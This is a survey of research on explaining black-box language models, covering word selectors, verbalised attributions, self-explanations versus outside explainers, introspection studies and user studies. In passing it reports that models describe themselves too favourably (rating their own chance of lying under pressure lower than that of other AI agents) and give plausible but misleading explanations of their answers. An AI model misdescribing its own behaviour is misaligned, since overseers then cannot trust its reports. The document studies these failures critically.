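Even 880 queries are too many for a service that has to explain every answer immediately. Hwang, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, do the work in advance by training a small network, called a selector, to pick out the few words that matter in an input. Explaining a new input then takes one pass through the selector, with no search through altered copies.

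The same researchers describe an earlier version in a 2025 paper, *Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models*. A separate language model turns each word into an embedding, and the selector gives the word a probability of being kept. A program makes a random choice for each word using these probabilities, replaces the rejected words with a neutral one such as "the", and sends the result to the target. Training looks for the selector that minimises

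$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(g(x),g(\tilde x)\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_0\big]$$

Here *g* is the target, *x̃* is the altered text and ‖*m*‖₀ is the number of words kept. The loss ℓ penalises bad predictions, and λ sets the penalty for each word kept. The program can't calculate gradients through a black box, so it uses REINFORCE, which needs only the target's outputs and makes choices more likely if they led to a low total penalty.

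Training still takes many queries. The 2025 version used eight altered copies of each training text in each of 40 rounds, or 320 queries per text. With 1,000 training texts, that would be 320,000 queries, as many as LIME needs for 64 explanations at 5,000 copies each. Training would therefore save money for a company that explains thousands of verdicts from one judge, but not for a developer with a single blocked question.

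The target classified 73.3% of film reviews correctly when it saw only the 10% of words that the selector kept, compared with 49.6% for LIME's choice of words and 85.9% for the full text. But these figures measure accuracy against the correct labels, not agreement with the target's original answers, and the training loss also uses the correct labels. If the judge wrongly blocks the fish question, training rewards the selector for keeping words that lead to "harmless", such as "cooking". The explanation could then miss the words that caused the block. LMExplainer has a similar problem, because its training pulls it away from the language model's mistakes. Hwang and colleagues also describe the altered texts as natural input, which is hard to accept because nine of every ten words are "the".

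The 2026 version adds a graph of linguistic structure so that the selected words form coherent groups instead of scattering across the text. According to the abstract, it outperforms other black-box methods and even methods with access to gradients. Coherent groups should be easier to turn into sentences, but if the target model reacts to scattered words, a preference for coherence could hide that.

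Another way to save money is to calculate the explanation on a cheaper model. Liu, Yu and colleagues do this in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, after checking statistically that the cheaper model agrees with the expensive one on similar inputs.

### Six ways of wording an explanation

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared verbalised attributions with explanations written by the target model. The targets were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia passages that includes some questions the passages don't answer. Each of the 1,204 test cases paired two questions about the same passage.

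The reader was GPT-5-mini. It received the first question and the target's answer, then predicted the target's answer to the second question, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. MExGen computed the word-importance scores using L-SHAP and the target's output probabilities, so the results don't cover targets that return only text.

One question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the target correctly answered "Arthur Woolf". The top-ranked sentence stated that Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented the engine in 1805. The top-ranked word was "Arthur". The table shows what each format did with this, and the gain in exactly correct predictions over all test cases, in percentage points:

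| Format | In the Woolf example | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | Quotes the whole sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Word template | Names "Arthur" | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Hybrid template | Quotes the sentence and names "Arthur" | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rewrite by GPT-4o-mini | Cites the fact that Woolf patented the engine in 1805 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Target's explanation after answering | Cites the same fact | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
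| Target's reasoning before answering | Notes that the patent dates from 1805, not 1804 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The hybrid template is the fairest comparison for the rewrite, because GPT-4o-mini also received both the sentence and the word. Its instructions were to write one concise sentence, add no facts and highlight the important words. In the Woolf example, it left out the 1804 invention and did not emphasize "Arthur". It also attributed the answer to one fact in the sentence, although MExGen's score applied to the whole sentence.

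That omission matters because the reader apparently never saw the passage. Hong and Roth define the task as if the reader had the passage, but their published prompts contain only the questions, the target's first answer and the explanation. A quoted sentence therefore supplies facts from the passage as well as information about the target. If the second question is when Woolf found a way to reduce heating and cooling, the reader can predict "1804" from the full quotation but has to guess from the rewrite.

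Hong and Roth tested for this by quoting random sentences from the passage. For Llama, random sentences gave a gain of 4.5 points and the top-ranked sentence gave 16.9, so they conclude that the ranking provides real information. The result doesn't settle whether that information is about Llama. The top-ranked sentence will often be the one that answers the first question, and SQuAD's unanswerable questions imitate answerable ones, so the second question may well concern the same sentence. Someone who had never queried Llama could have picked that sentence too. A better test would show the reader the passage in both conditions.

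The ranking of formats also depends on the reader. For Llama, the hybrid template had only about half the gain of the sentence template, even though adding the word "Arthur" to a quotation shouldn't remove information. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader, both templates gained 3.9 points and the rewrite gained 0.6. The target's step-by-step reasoning still gained far more, at 17.9 points.

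Most of that benefit, though, was not specific to the target. The target also wrote its reasoning before answering, so that reasoning isn't a post hoc explanation.

Hong and Roth then trained a small model to imitate each target's answers, with or without the explanations as extra training material. The explanations weren't available at prediction time. Adding attribution sentences from the three templates changed the small model's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points, but Mistral's raised it by only 3.3. The attribution sentences had helped a reader that could consult them, but as training material they did little to help the small model imitate the targets.

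For someone who already has attribution scores, a template that quotes the evidence is still fairly clearly the practical choice. It takes almost no effort to produce and did at least as well as a free-form rewrite with both readers.

### Finding the step that failed

Checking whether the scores misdescribe the target requires querying it again. The developer could edit the fish question, as in the test of CLoVE's concepts, by replacing a high-scoring word and then a low-scoring one. If replacing the low-scoring word has more effect, the scores are wrong. Random choices are a useful baseline and surprisingly hard to beat. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared ways of finding important words on six text-classification datasets. Only one method, a search that the paper introduced, consistently beat random search.

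A reader can check whether the sentence misdescribes the scores without access to the target model. Every reason in the sentence should match something in the score table, with the right direction and roughly the right weight. "Violent request" fails this check because the table has no entry for violence. A program can look for literal words, but checking paraphrases requires a person or a language model. One way to do this is to give someone only the sentence, ask which words counted for and against the verdict, and compare the answer with the table.

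A related task suggests that errors in the wording may be common. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026), small language models described changes that would alter a recommender system's suggestions. Before extra training, their texts scored 0.32–0.39 for correctness and 0.62–0.88 for linguistic quality. Training on preferred examples raised correctness to only 0.39–0.52.

The two checks can give different results. If the judge does react to violence, the rewrite about beheading describes the judge correctly even though nothing in the scores supports it. The rewrite would do well on a prediction test, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the attribution method had found the reason. Comparing several wordings of the same scores, as Hong and Roth did, at least shows how much the wording contributes.

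### What a list of scores leaves out

A sentence can accurately report correct scores and still omit the rule the target follows. Suppose judge A blocks a message only if it contains both "cut" and a body part, while judge B blocks a message that contains either. Both block "How do I cut off the heads?"

| Words present | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| "cut" and "heads" | Blocks | Blocks |
| Only "cut" | Allows | Blocks |
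| Only "heads" | Allows | Blocks |
| Neither | Allows | Allows |

If a block counts as 1 and an allowed message as 0, the Shapley value of "cut" is the average of its effect when added before "heads" and its effect when added after. These effects are 0 and 1 for judge A, and 1 and 0 for judge B, so the average is 0.5 for both. By symmetry, "heads" also gets 0.5. Since the scores are identical, any sentence based only on them must be the same for both judges, even though judge A allows "How do I cut carrots?" and judge B blocks it.

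Leave-one-out does separate the two judges. Both words score 1 for judge A, because removing either one changes its verdict. Neither removal changes judge B's verdict, so both words score 0, which looks as if neither mattered. Hwang and colleagues warn of this problem in large language models, which can be so robust to the loss of one word that every word gets a similar score.

A language model that rewrites the scores can't recover the missing rule. If it writes that the judge objected to the combination of cutting and a body part, it is guessing. The developer can find the rule by testing all four rows of the table. A method such as Anchors can state judge A's rule directly because it searches for sets of words.

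A plain list also leaves out what the answer is compared with. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" makes "barking" more likely than "crying", while "stop" makes it more likely than "walking". Which word matters most depends on the alternative, so a sentence that names only one word also needs to name the alternative.

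A list also can't score something that isn't in the input. One of Hong and Roth's passages mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, and the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the reader predicted that the target would answer "1890". After reading in the target's reasoning that the passage never mentions an Eastern office, the reader correctly predicted that the target would decline to answer. An attribution method could have highlighted the sentence about the Western office, but someone would still have had to notice that the passage didn't mention an Eastern one.

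## Does a model explain itself better than an outsider can?

A target model's own explanation of its behaviour seems to be slightly more useful than one from another model that has no information about that behaviour. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, self-explanations removed roughly 30% of a reader's prediction errors for most models, and explanations by other models gave about nine-tenths of that benefit. However, in one comparison from 2026, an outside model that had learned from many of the target's answers predicted the target's behaviour better than the target did.

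### Asking the model or studying it

If the judge behind the cooking app can write free text, the developer can ask it why it blocked the fish question. This takes one message, while LIME may need thousands of altered copies of the question. The same weights that produced the verdict also produce the explanation, so the explanation might contain information that an outsider can't get.

A model's self-explanation can be plausible but false, and models may describe themselves too favourably. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to estimate how often they, and capable AI agents in general, would do harmful things such as lie under pressure. The models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

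An outside explainer has no answer of its own to justify. But it has access only to behaviour, so it can't distinguish two judges that have given the same verdicts. It can also still rationalise, as the component that writes LMExplainer's explanations did. Its advantage is that it works on guardrails that return only a label and can't explain themselves.

### How much self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets. Six contain records of people, and the seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models acted as readers and made predictions with and without the target's explanation.

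Every target's explanations helped on average. They raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. These are the results for six of the targets:

| Target | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Share of possible improvement | All five readers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
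| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations, but size made no consistent difference among the commercial models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a strong effect of size on a related task, in which a model edits an input to change its own prediction.

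The subject mattered more than the choice of model. Averaged over all targets, explanations achieved 42.8% of the possible improvement in predictions on diabetes records, but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas in Moral Machines. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of these dilemmas made predictions worse, scoring −30.4%. Mayne and colleagues also tried two models on questions about social bias and got low scores of 9.4% and 2.9%.

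For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users helped more than the reasoning the models produced before answering. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the target's stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, although stated confidence did not predict whether the target's answer was correct.

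Part of the benefit may have little to do with the reasons in the explanations. Without explanations, readers expected the target to change its answer too often. When the target repeated its answer, Qwen3-32B as a reader wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Its overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If the target repeated its answer in 65% of all pairs, the drop in wrong predictions of change would account for the whole gain, since 0.65 × 18.4 is about 12. The explanations would then have given no net help in predicting actual changes, which matter most to a developer. Telling the reader how often the target repeats its answer would be a useful control.

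### When every reader gets it wrong

The last column of the table gives the rate of highly misleading explanations, which Mayne and colleagues put at 5–15% across models. The rate includes cases whether or not the readers were right without the explanation, so it is an upper limit on how often an explanation turned five correct predictions into five wrong ones.

One case from Moral Machines is hard to excuse in this way. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving" into people. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the four men on the crossing and sparing the women in the car.

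Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this pair of dilemmas, after defending its first answer with a principle against actively causing harm. Both models chose the outcome that killed men each time, so a preference for sparing women would predict all four answers, while the stated principle predicts only two. One pair of dilemmas, with each version answered once per model, isn't enough to show that either model generally has this preference.

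In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained this mainly by her executive job. It predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both differed, the pair doesn't show which one affected the prediction.

These examples aren't typical failures. On the income data, changes in race, sex or age hardly affected the rate of highly misleading explanations. On the breast-cancer data, the rate was 83% higher when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is models' trouble describing how they use task-relevant features, rather than hidden social bias.

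### Replacing the explanation with another model's

Most of the improvement remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced the target model's explanations with explanations of the same answer from models outside its family. The readers also came from other families, in case a model can more easily use explanations from its own family.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude cited low pay and a junior position for someone of her age and education. A second employee differed only in having a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's answer about the second employee correctly from that model's own explanation and incorrectly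 from the other's.

Such clear cases must have been uncommon, because the average difference was small. The table gives the share of possible improvement, using up to three of the strongest models in each family:

| Target's family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
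| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant. In terms of accuracy, they amount to roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per 1,000, given that the readers were already right about 71–73% of the time without an explanation. The advantage was largest on breast cancer (4.6 points) and smallest on Moral Machines (0.9).

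On average, models explained themselves better than even stronger outsiders did. The Gemma models are weaker than most of the models that replaced them as explainers, yet their own explanations did slightly better. When the researchers swapped explanations only between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, self-explanations had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.9 points, depending on the target and how much reasoning it was set to do. But the figures in the table average over all the outsiders, so they don't show how well the best one did, which someone choosing an explainer would want to know.

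### What the outsiders had seen

Each outsider answered the question itself and explained its own answer, and the researchers used that explanation if the answer matched the target's. They did not ask the outsiders to explain the target, show them its behaviour, or tell them which model it was.

This makes the experiment a good test of whether any reasonable explanation of an answer will do, but a poor test of how well an outsider can explain a model. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but no outsider in the experiment tried to derive anything from those inputs and outputs. In the employee example, someone with black-box access could have changed only the time at the company, then only the degree, and seen which change altered GPT-5.2's prediction. Anchors, SASC and GloVE all depend on collecting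 many answers, so the result doesn't apply to them.

Blandfort and Pawar gave their outsider more information. They measured how often 12 model setups behaved in certain ways across many situations. One of their nine evaluations, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. Each model then predicted its own rates. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is perfect.

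The models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they could also see their own measured rates in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records and the model's name. It may have done better partly because it was more capable than some of the models. But the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's, which suggests that the useful information was in the records.

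Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The models' answers about themselves therefore seem to reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Larger models were no better at identifying their own peculiarities.

These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because the tasks are different. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates of behaviour over many situations, while Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind one answer and tested them on a closely similar question. A model could do reasonably well at the second task and badly at the first. If so, it would be better to ask the judge about one blocked question, but to study its verdicts to find its general policy. Researchers could compare self-explanation with an outsider's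 explanations directly by giving the outsider a few hundred of the target's answers, letting it send its own queries, and testing its explanations on the same 7,000 pairs.

### Self-knowledge or resemblance?

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. There are simpler explanations for at least some of the advantage.

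Many of the target models reason in text before they reply, and their explanations can draw on that text. This gives them an advantage over outsiders, but it is little evidence that they have access to their internal computation. However, the Gemma models had an advantage even though they don't produce such reasoning, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept theirs when the researchers switched reasoning off.

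The order of answer and explanation may also contribute to a model's advantage in explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues varied it at random, so the target sometimes wrote its explanation first. The explanation can then influence the answer, which makes the two more likely to match. An explanation written first also isn't post hoc. The comparison with other models combines both orders, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is when the answer comes first.

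A model might explain its answers better than an outsider only because the same learned associations shape both its answers and its explanations. This possibility is the hardest to exclude. Suppose GPT-5.2 has learned from its training data that new employees tend to leave. That association affects both its prediction and the reasons it gives when asked. The explanation will then fit the answer even if the model did not observe how it reached that answer. Any other model with the same associations would explain the answer equally well. Mayne and colleagues took outsiders only from other families, which excluded the models most likely to share the target's associations. Swapping in explanations from a closely related model would be a better test.

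In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald compared models' answers about sentences, such as which of two is grammatical, with the probabilities the models give to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from the similarity between models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey concludes from this and other studies that models do predict themselves better than they predict other models, because they have access to their own learned abstractions. He doesn't think this demonstrates any awareness of their own processing.

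Other experiments support self-knowledge more strongly. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model on records of that behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted more accurately. This is stronger evidence than the swapped explanations because the second model had seen how the first behaved. Resemblance could still explain the result, since a model can predict its answer to a hypothetical question by working out how it would answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found a similar advantage without special training when models estimated how often they would give each possible answer.

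Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about the choices. An outsider could probably have estimated the weights too, by fitting a linear model to enough of the choices, but the target model could report them without that work.

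Models have also clearly failed some tests of self-knowledge. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

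Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that even privileged access wouldn't prove introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. A developer who wants to predict what a filter will do doesn't need to settle that question, because an explainer that merely resembles the filter is still useful if the resemblance makes its explanations more accurate. But the distinction matters when the explanation concerns something that common associations wouldn't reveal, such as an accidental dependence on punctuation.

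### Training a model to describe itself

Asking an existing model for reasons relies on whatever ability it happens to have. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models for the job and compared them with other models that received the same training. One of their three tasks concerns the effect of removing part of the input:

1. The researchers give the target a multiple-choice question with a hint added, such as "Hint: The answer is B".
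2. They remove the hint and record whether the answer changes, and to what.
3. They train an explainer to predict this result from the question with the hint still in place.

Before training, Qwen3-8B claimed that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions so that it would change in roughly half of the cases. The table shows how often the trained explainers got the whole result right:

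| Target | Explainer trained from the target itself | Explainer trained from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The advantage was 25.3 points for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama, even though this time the outsider had learned from many examples of the target's behaviour. The reason may again be resemblance: a copy of Qwen can try to predict what Qwen answers without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to learn from the examples which mistakes Qwen makes.

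Someone with black-box access can also get the result directly by deleting the hint and sending the question again, which is how Li and colleagues obtained the correct explanations for training. A trained explainer makes that query unnecessary but can't be more accurate than it. The explainer also makes only a fixed-form statement about one named part of the input. It doesn't search the input for what mattered, so the developer would already have to suspect "cut off" before asking about it.

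The other two tasks need access to the target's internals because the explainer takes lists of numbers from inside the target as input. In one, the explainer describes what kind of text activates a particular internal feature. In the other, it predicts how the answer changes when researchers replace some of the target's activations with activations from a different input. The hint task uses only text, but training an explainer from the target still requires its weights or a fine-tuning service from its owner.

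The feature-description results supply the missing comparison between a model and its close relatives. For features of Llama-3.1-8B, an explainer trained from the same model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions. One trained from its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and one trained from Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. For features of Gemma-2-9B, an explainer trained from the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, and one trained from Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. In both cases, an explainer trained from the target model had no advantage over one trained from a close relative. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's.

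Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, a model trained on records of its own behaviour began to behave differently, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which the trained model's explanations matched its changed behaviour better than they matched the labels it had learned from. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training a copy of the target and leaving the target itself unchanged. The copy is then technically an outsider, because it explains answers that a different model gave.

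## Do the explanations help people predict the model?

Explanations seem to help people only a little, and few researchers have tested this. Hong and Roth found in January 2026 that 28 volunteers became two percentage points better at predicting GPT-4's answers after reading its explanations, and much more confident. MaNtLE's rules helped crowd workers more often than they hurt, but the study was small and used only MaNtLE's most confident rules. People predicted a judge's verdicts about as well with GloVE's rules as with those of an older method. LMExplainer's participants rated it highly but made no predictions.

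| Explanations | Participants | Task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE | 23 crowd workers | Predict an income classifier | LIME and Anchors |
| MaNtLE | 25 people studying for a degree | Rate the explanations | LIME and Anchors |
| GloVE | 18 colleagues of the researchers | Predict a judge's verdicts, then rate the rules | GELPE |
| LMExplainer | Experts (number not given) and 50 crowd workers | Rate the explanations | Nothing |
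| GPT-4's self-explanations | 28 student volunteers | Predict GPT-4's answers | No explanation |

### Predicting an income classifier

Menon and colleagues hired 23 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether a classifier would put a person's income above or below $50,000. The workers made predictions, read explanations from MaNtLE, LIME or Anchors, and predicted again. One test used slightly altered rows of data and another used rows from the test set.

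| | Cases where predictions improved | Cases where they got worse | Accuracy on altered rows | Accuracy on test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% | 53.8% → 60.8% | 66.1% → 67.7% |
| LIME | 15% | 38% | 71.5% → 67.7% | 60.0% → 56.9% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% | 63.1% → 55.4% | 67.7% → 63.8% |

LIME and Anchors had their normal number of classifier calls this time, so the 15-call limit doesn't explain MaNtLE's lead. In both tests, readers were less accurate after seeing LIME or Anchors explanations than before. These methods explain single predictions, and readers may have applied the explanations to rows where they didn't hold.

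The first two columns are based on few observations. The smallest number of cases per method that would give all six percentages is 26. If there were 26, predictions improved in 12 cases with MaNtLE, five with Anchors and four with LIME.

The groups also started from different levels. On the altered rows, MaNtLE's readers were right 53.8% of the time before reading the explanations, compared with 71.5% for LIME's readers. A group with a low first score has more room to improve, and its score will tend to rise on a second try even without help. After reading, MaNtLE's group was still behind LIME's. Menon and colleagues caution that such differences between workers make raw accuracies misleading, so they emphasise the share of improved cases, but that share also depends on where each group started. The fairest comparison is probably between MaNtLE and Anchors on the test rows, where the two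 groups started within two points of each other. MaNtLE's readers gained 1.6 points and Anchors' readers lost 3.9.

The workers didn't see MaNtLE's usual output either. People in a pilot had trouble interpreting quantifiers such as "certainly", so Menon and colleagues turned them back into numbers. For example, "If Education not equal to Dropout, then Income is certainly >50K" became "95% of the time, the Income is >50K if Education not equal to Dropout". The explanations needed these numbers to be understood, even though one reason for using sentences was that people struggle with scores.

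Pilot workers also gave poor ratings to explanations with low confidence. Menon and colleagues therefore used only cases where the stated confidence of MaNtLE's rule was at least 85%, which they describe as a way to make the evaluation fair. This filter favours MaNtLE, because it selects cases by MaNtLE's own confidence. Someone with ten labelled rows has to take whatever rule MaNtLE produces, including a low-confidence one worded with "sometimes".

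People also already know something about income, so their predictions reflect their own beliefs as well as the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study designed to avoid this. Participants predicted an AI's decisions in a task where neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition could help, so anyone who beat chance must have learned something about the decision rule. The paper calls this a minimal requirement for an explanation and notes that meeting it doesn't necessarily mean people and the AI will work well together.

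### Predicting a safety judge

IBM researchers split 18 colleagues into two groups to test their explainer, GloVE. One group read GloVE's rules for a safety judge, and the other read rules from GELPE, which are based on individual words. Each person then predicted whether the judge would call each of ten XSTest prompts harmful or harmless. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%.

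With nine people in each group, that is a difference of about two predictions out of 90. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, though their conclusion mentions a marginal improvement in understanding. The groups were too small to reliably detect a small difference. If every prediction is independent, 90 predictions per group give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 20 points, and that chance drops quickly for smaller differences.

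Nobody made predictions without any rules, so neither set can be said to have helped. Always answering "harmless" might have done just as well.

GloVE's rules also limited how well people could predict the model, since even someone who applied them perfectly would often be wrong on XSTest. According to the researchers, participants also struggled to understand the rules. Such rules may not help a developer who wants to know which cooking questions the filter will block.

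### Slightly more accurate, much more confident

Hong and Roth's volunteers had a harder task, since they had to use an explanation of one answer to predict another. In one example, GPT-4's answer is that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The volunteer has to predict whether GPT-4 would also answer no if asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A reader could use GPT-4's explanation to argue for either prediction, because it mentions that pins have specific dimensions and weights, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would probably damage them.

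The starting questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require unstated facts to answer. The researchers chose 50 of these and wrote seven new questions for each, each by a different method. The volunteers ranged from undergraduates to doctoral students. Most used language models frequently, but only two knew much about explanation methods. For each new question, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, chose yes or no, and wrote down their reasons, first without the explanation and then with it.

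Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. For people, accuracy improved in five of the seven kinds of question, stayed the same in one and fell by two points in another, although Hong and Roth's abstract describes the improvement as consistent.

This sample is too small to establish a two-point gain. Two independent sets of 700 predictions would typically differ by 2.6 points by chance. Using the same questions twice makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study has limited power to detect small effects. With separate groups of people, the study would need about 9,200 predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain.

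The change in confidence is much larger and more worrying, because someone who feels sure what a filter will do is less likely to test it. Part of the increase may come from seeing each question a second time, and a group that answered twice without explanations would show how much.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned the National School Lunch Program, which provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch at school. According to another explanation, a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but the new question changed the conditions, and the volunteer couldn't tell from the explanation how GPT-4 would answer.

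In other cases, the explanation made a prediction worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous, and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, but they don't count how often correct predictions became wrong. A net gain of 15 could mean that 15 predictions were corrected and none made wrong, or that 60 were corrected and 45 made wrong. These are very different results for someone who relies on explanations, so MaNtLE's separate figures for improved and worsened cases are useful even though they are based on little data.

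### What people say about explanations

Menon and colleagues asked another 25 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For overall preference, MaNtLE scored 3.44 and LIME scored 2.16, a statistically significant difference that the paper's introduction highlights. Anchors scored 3.28, a gap of four rating points from MaNtLE when summed over all 25 people. MaNtLE and Anchors were also within a tenth of a point of each other on understandability and informativeness. Participants liked MaNtLE's plain wording, though some found its explanations "not descriptive enough".

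These ratings would not have predicted the results of the other MaNtLE study. People liked MaNtLE and Anchors almost equally, but in the other study MaNtLE's explanations improved predictions more often than they worsened them, while Anchors' explanations more often worsened them. Different people took part in the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

GloVE's participants also rated it above GELPE on every measure of satisfaction, but the difference was significant only for perceived usefulness (*p* = 0.04). Even with no real differences, testing seven independent ratings would give a 30% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. If the difference is real, people found GloVE's rules more useful but were not noticeably better at using them.

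LMExplainer's evaluation consists entirely of ratings. Chen and colleagues collected them for explanations of 20 commonsense questions. The experts had at least three years of research experience in language processing, and the 50 crowd workers were native English speakers with at least a high-school education. Participants answered on a three-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 1:

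| | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Understandability | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Satisfaction | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that general users can understand how language models reason from these explanations. But nobody had to predict an answer, so the ratings are evidence only that people found the texts clear and convincing. The paper reproduces examples from two earlier methods and criticises them as unclear, but the participants didn't rate those or any other competing explanations. People might also give 0.85 to any fluent paragraph that defends a sensible answer. The study could have included a baseline by asking GPT-3.5 to justify the same answers without LMExplainer's concepts and mixing those texts in with the others.

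The experts seem to have been generous even when the model was wrong. Suppose it got four of the 20 questions wrong, in line with its usual accuracy, and the experts gave full marks for accuracy to every explanation of a correct answer. The other four explanations must then have averaged 0.65 for the overall score to be 0.93. GPT-4, acting as the debugger, instead gave explanations of wrong answers low grades.

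### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this practice by citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between prediction scores and people's judgements of how useful explanations are. Mayne and colleagues' results on self-explanations also come from model readers. If such readers don't respond to explanations as people do, their scores may be poor evidence of how well the explanations help people.

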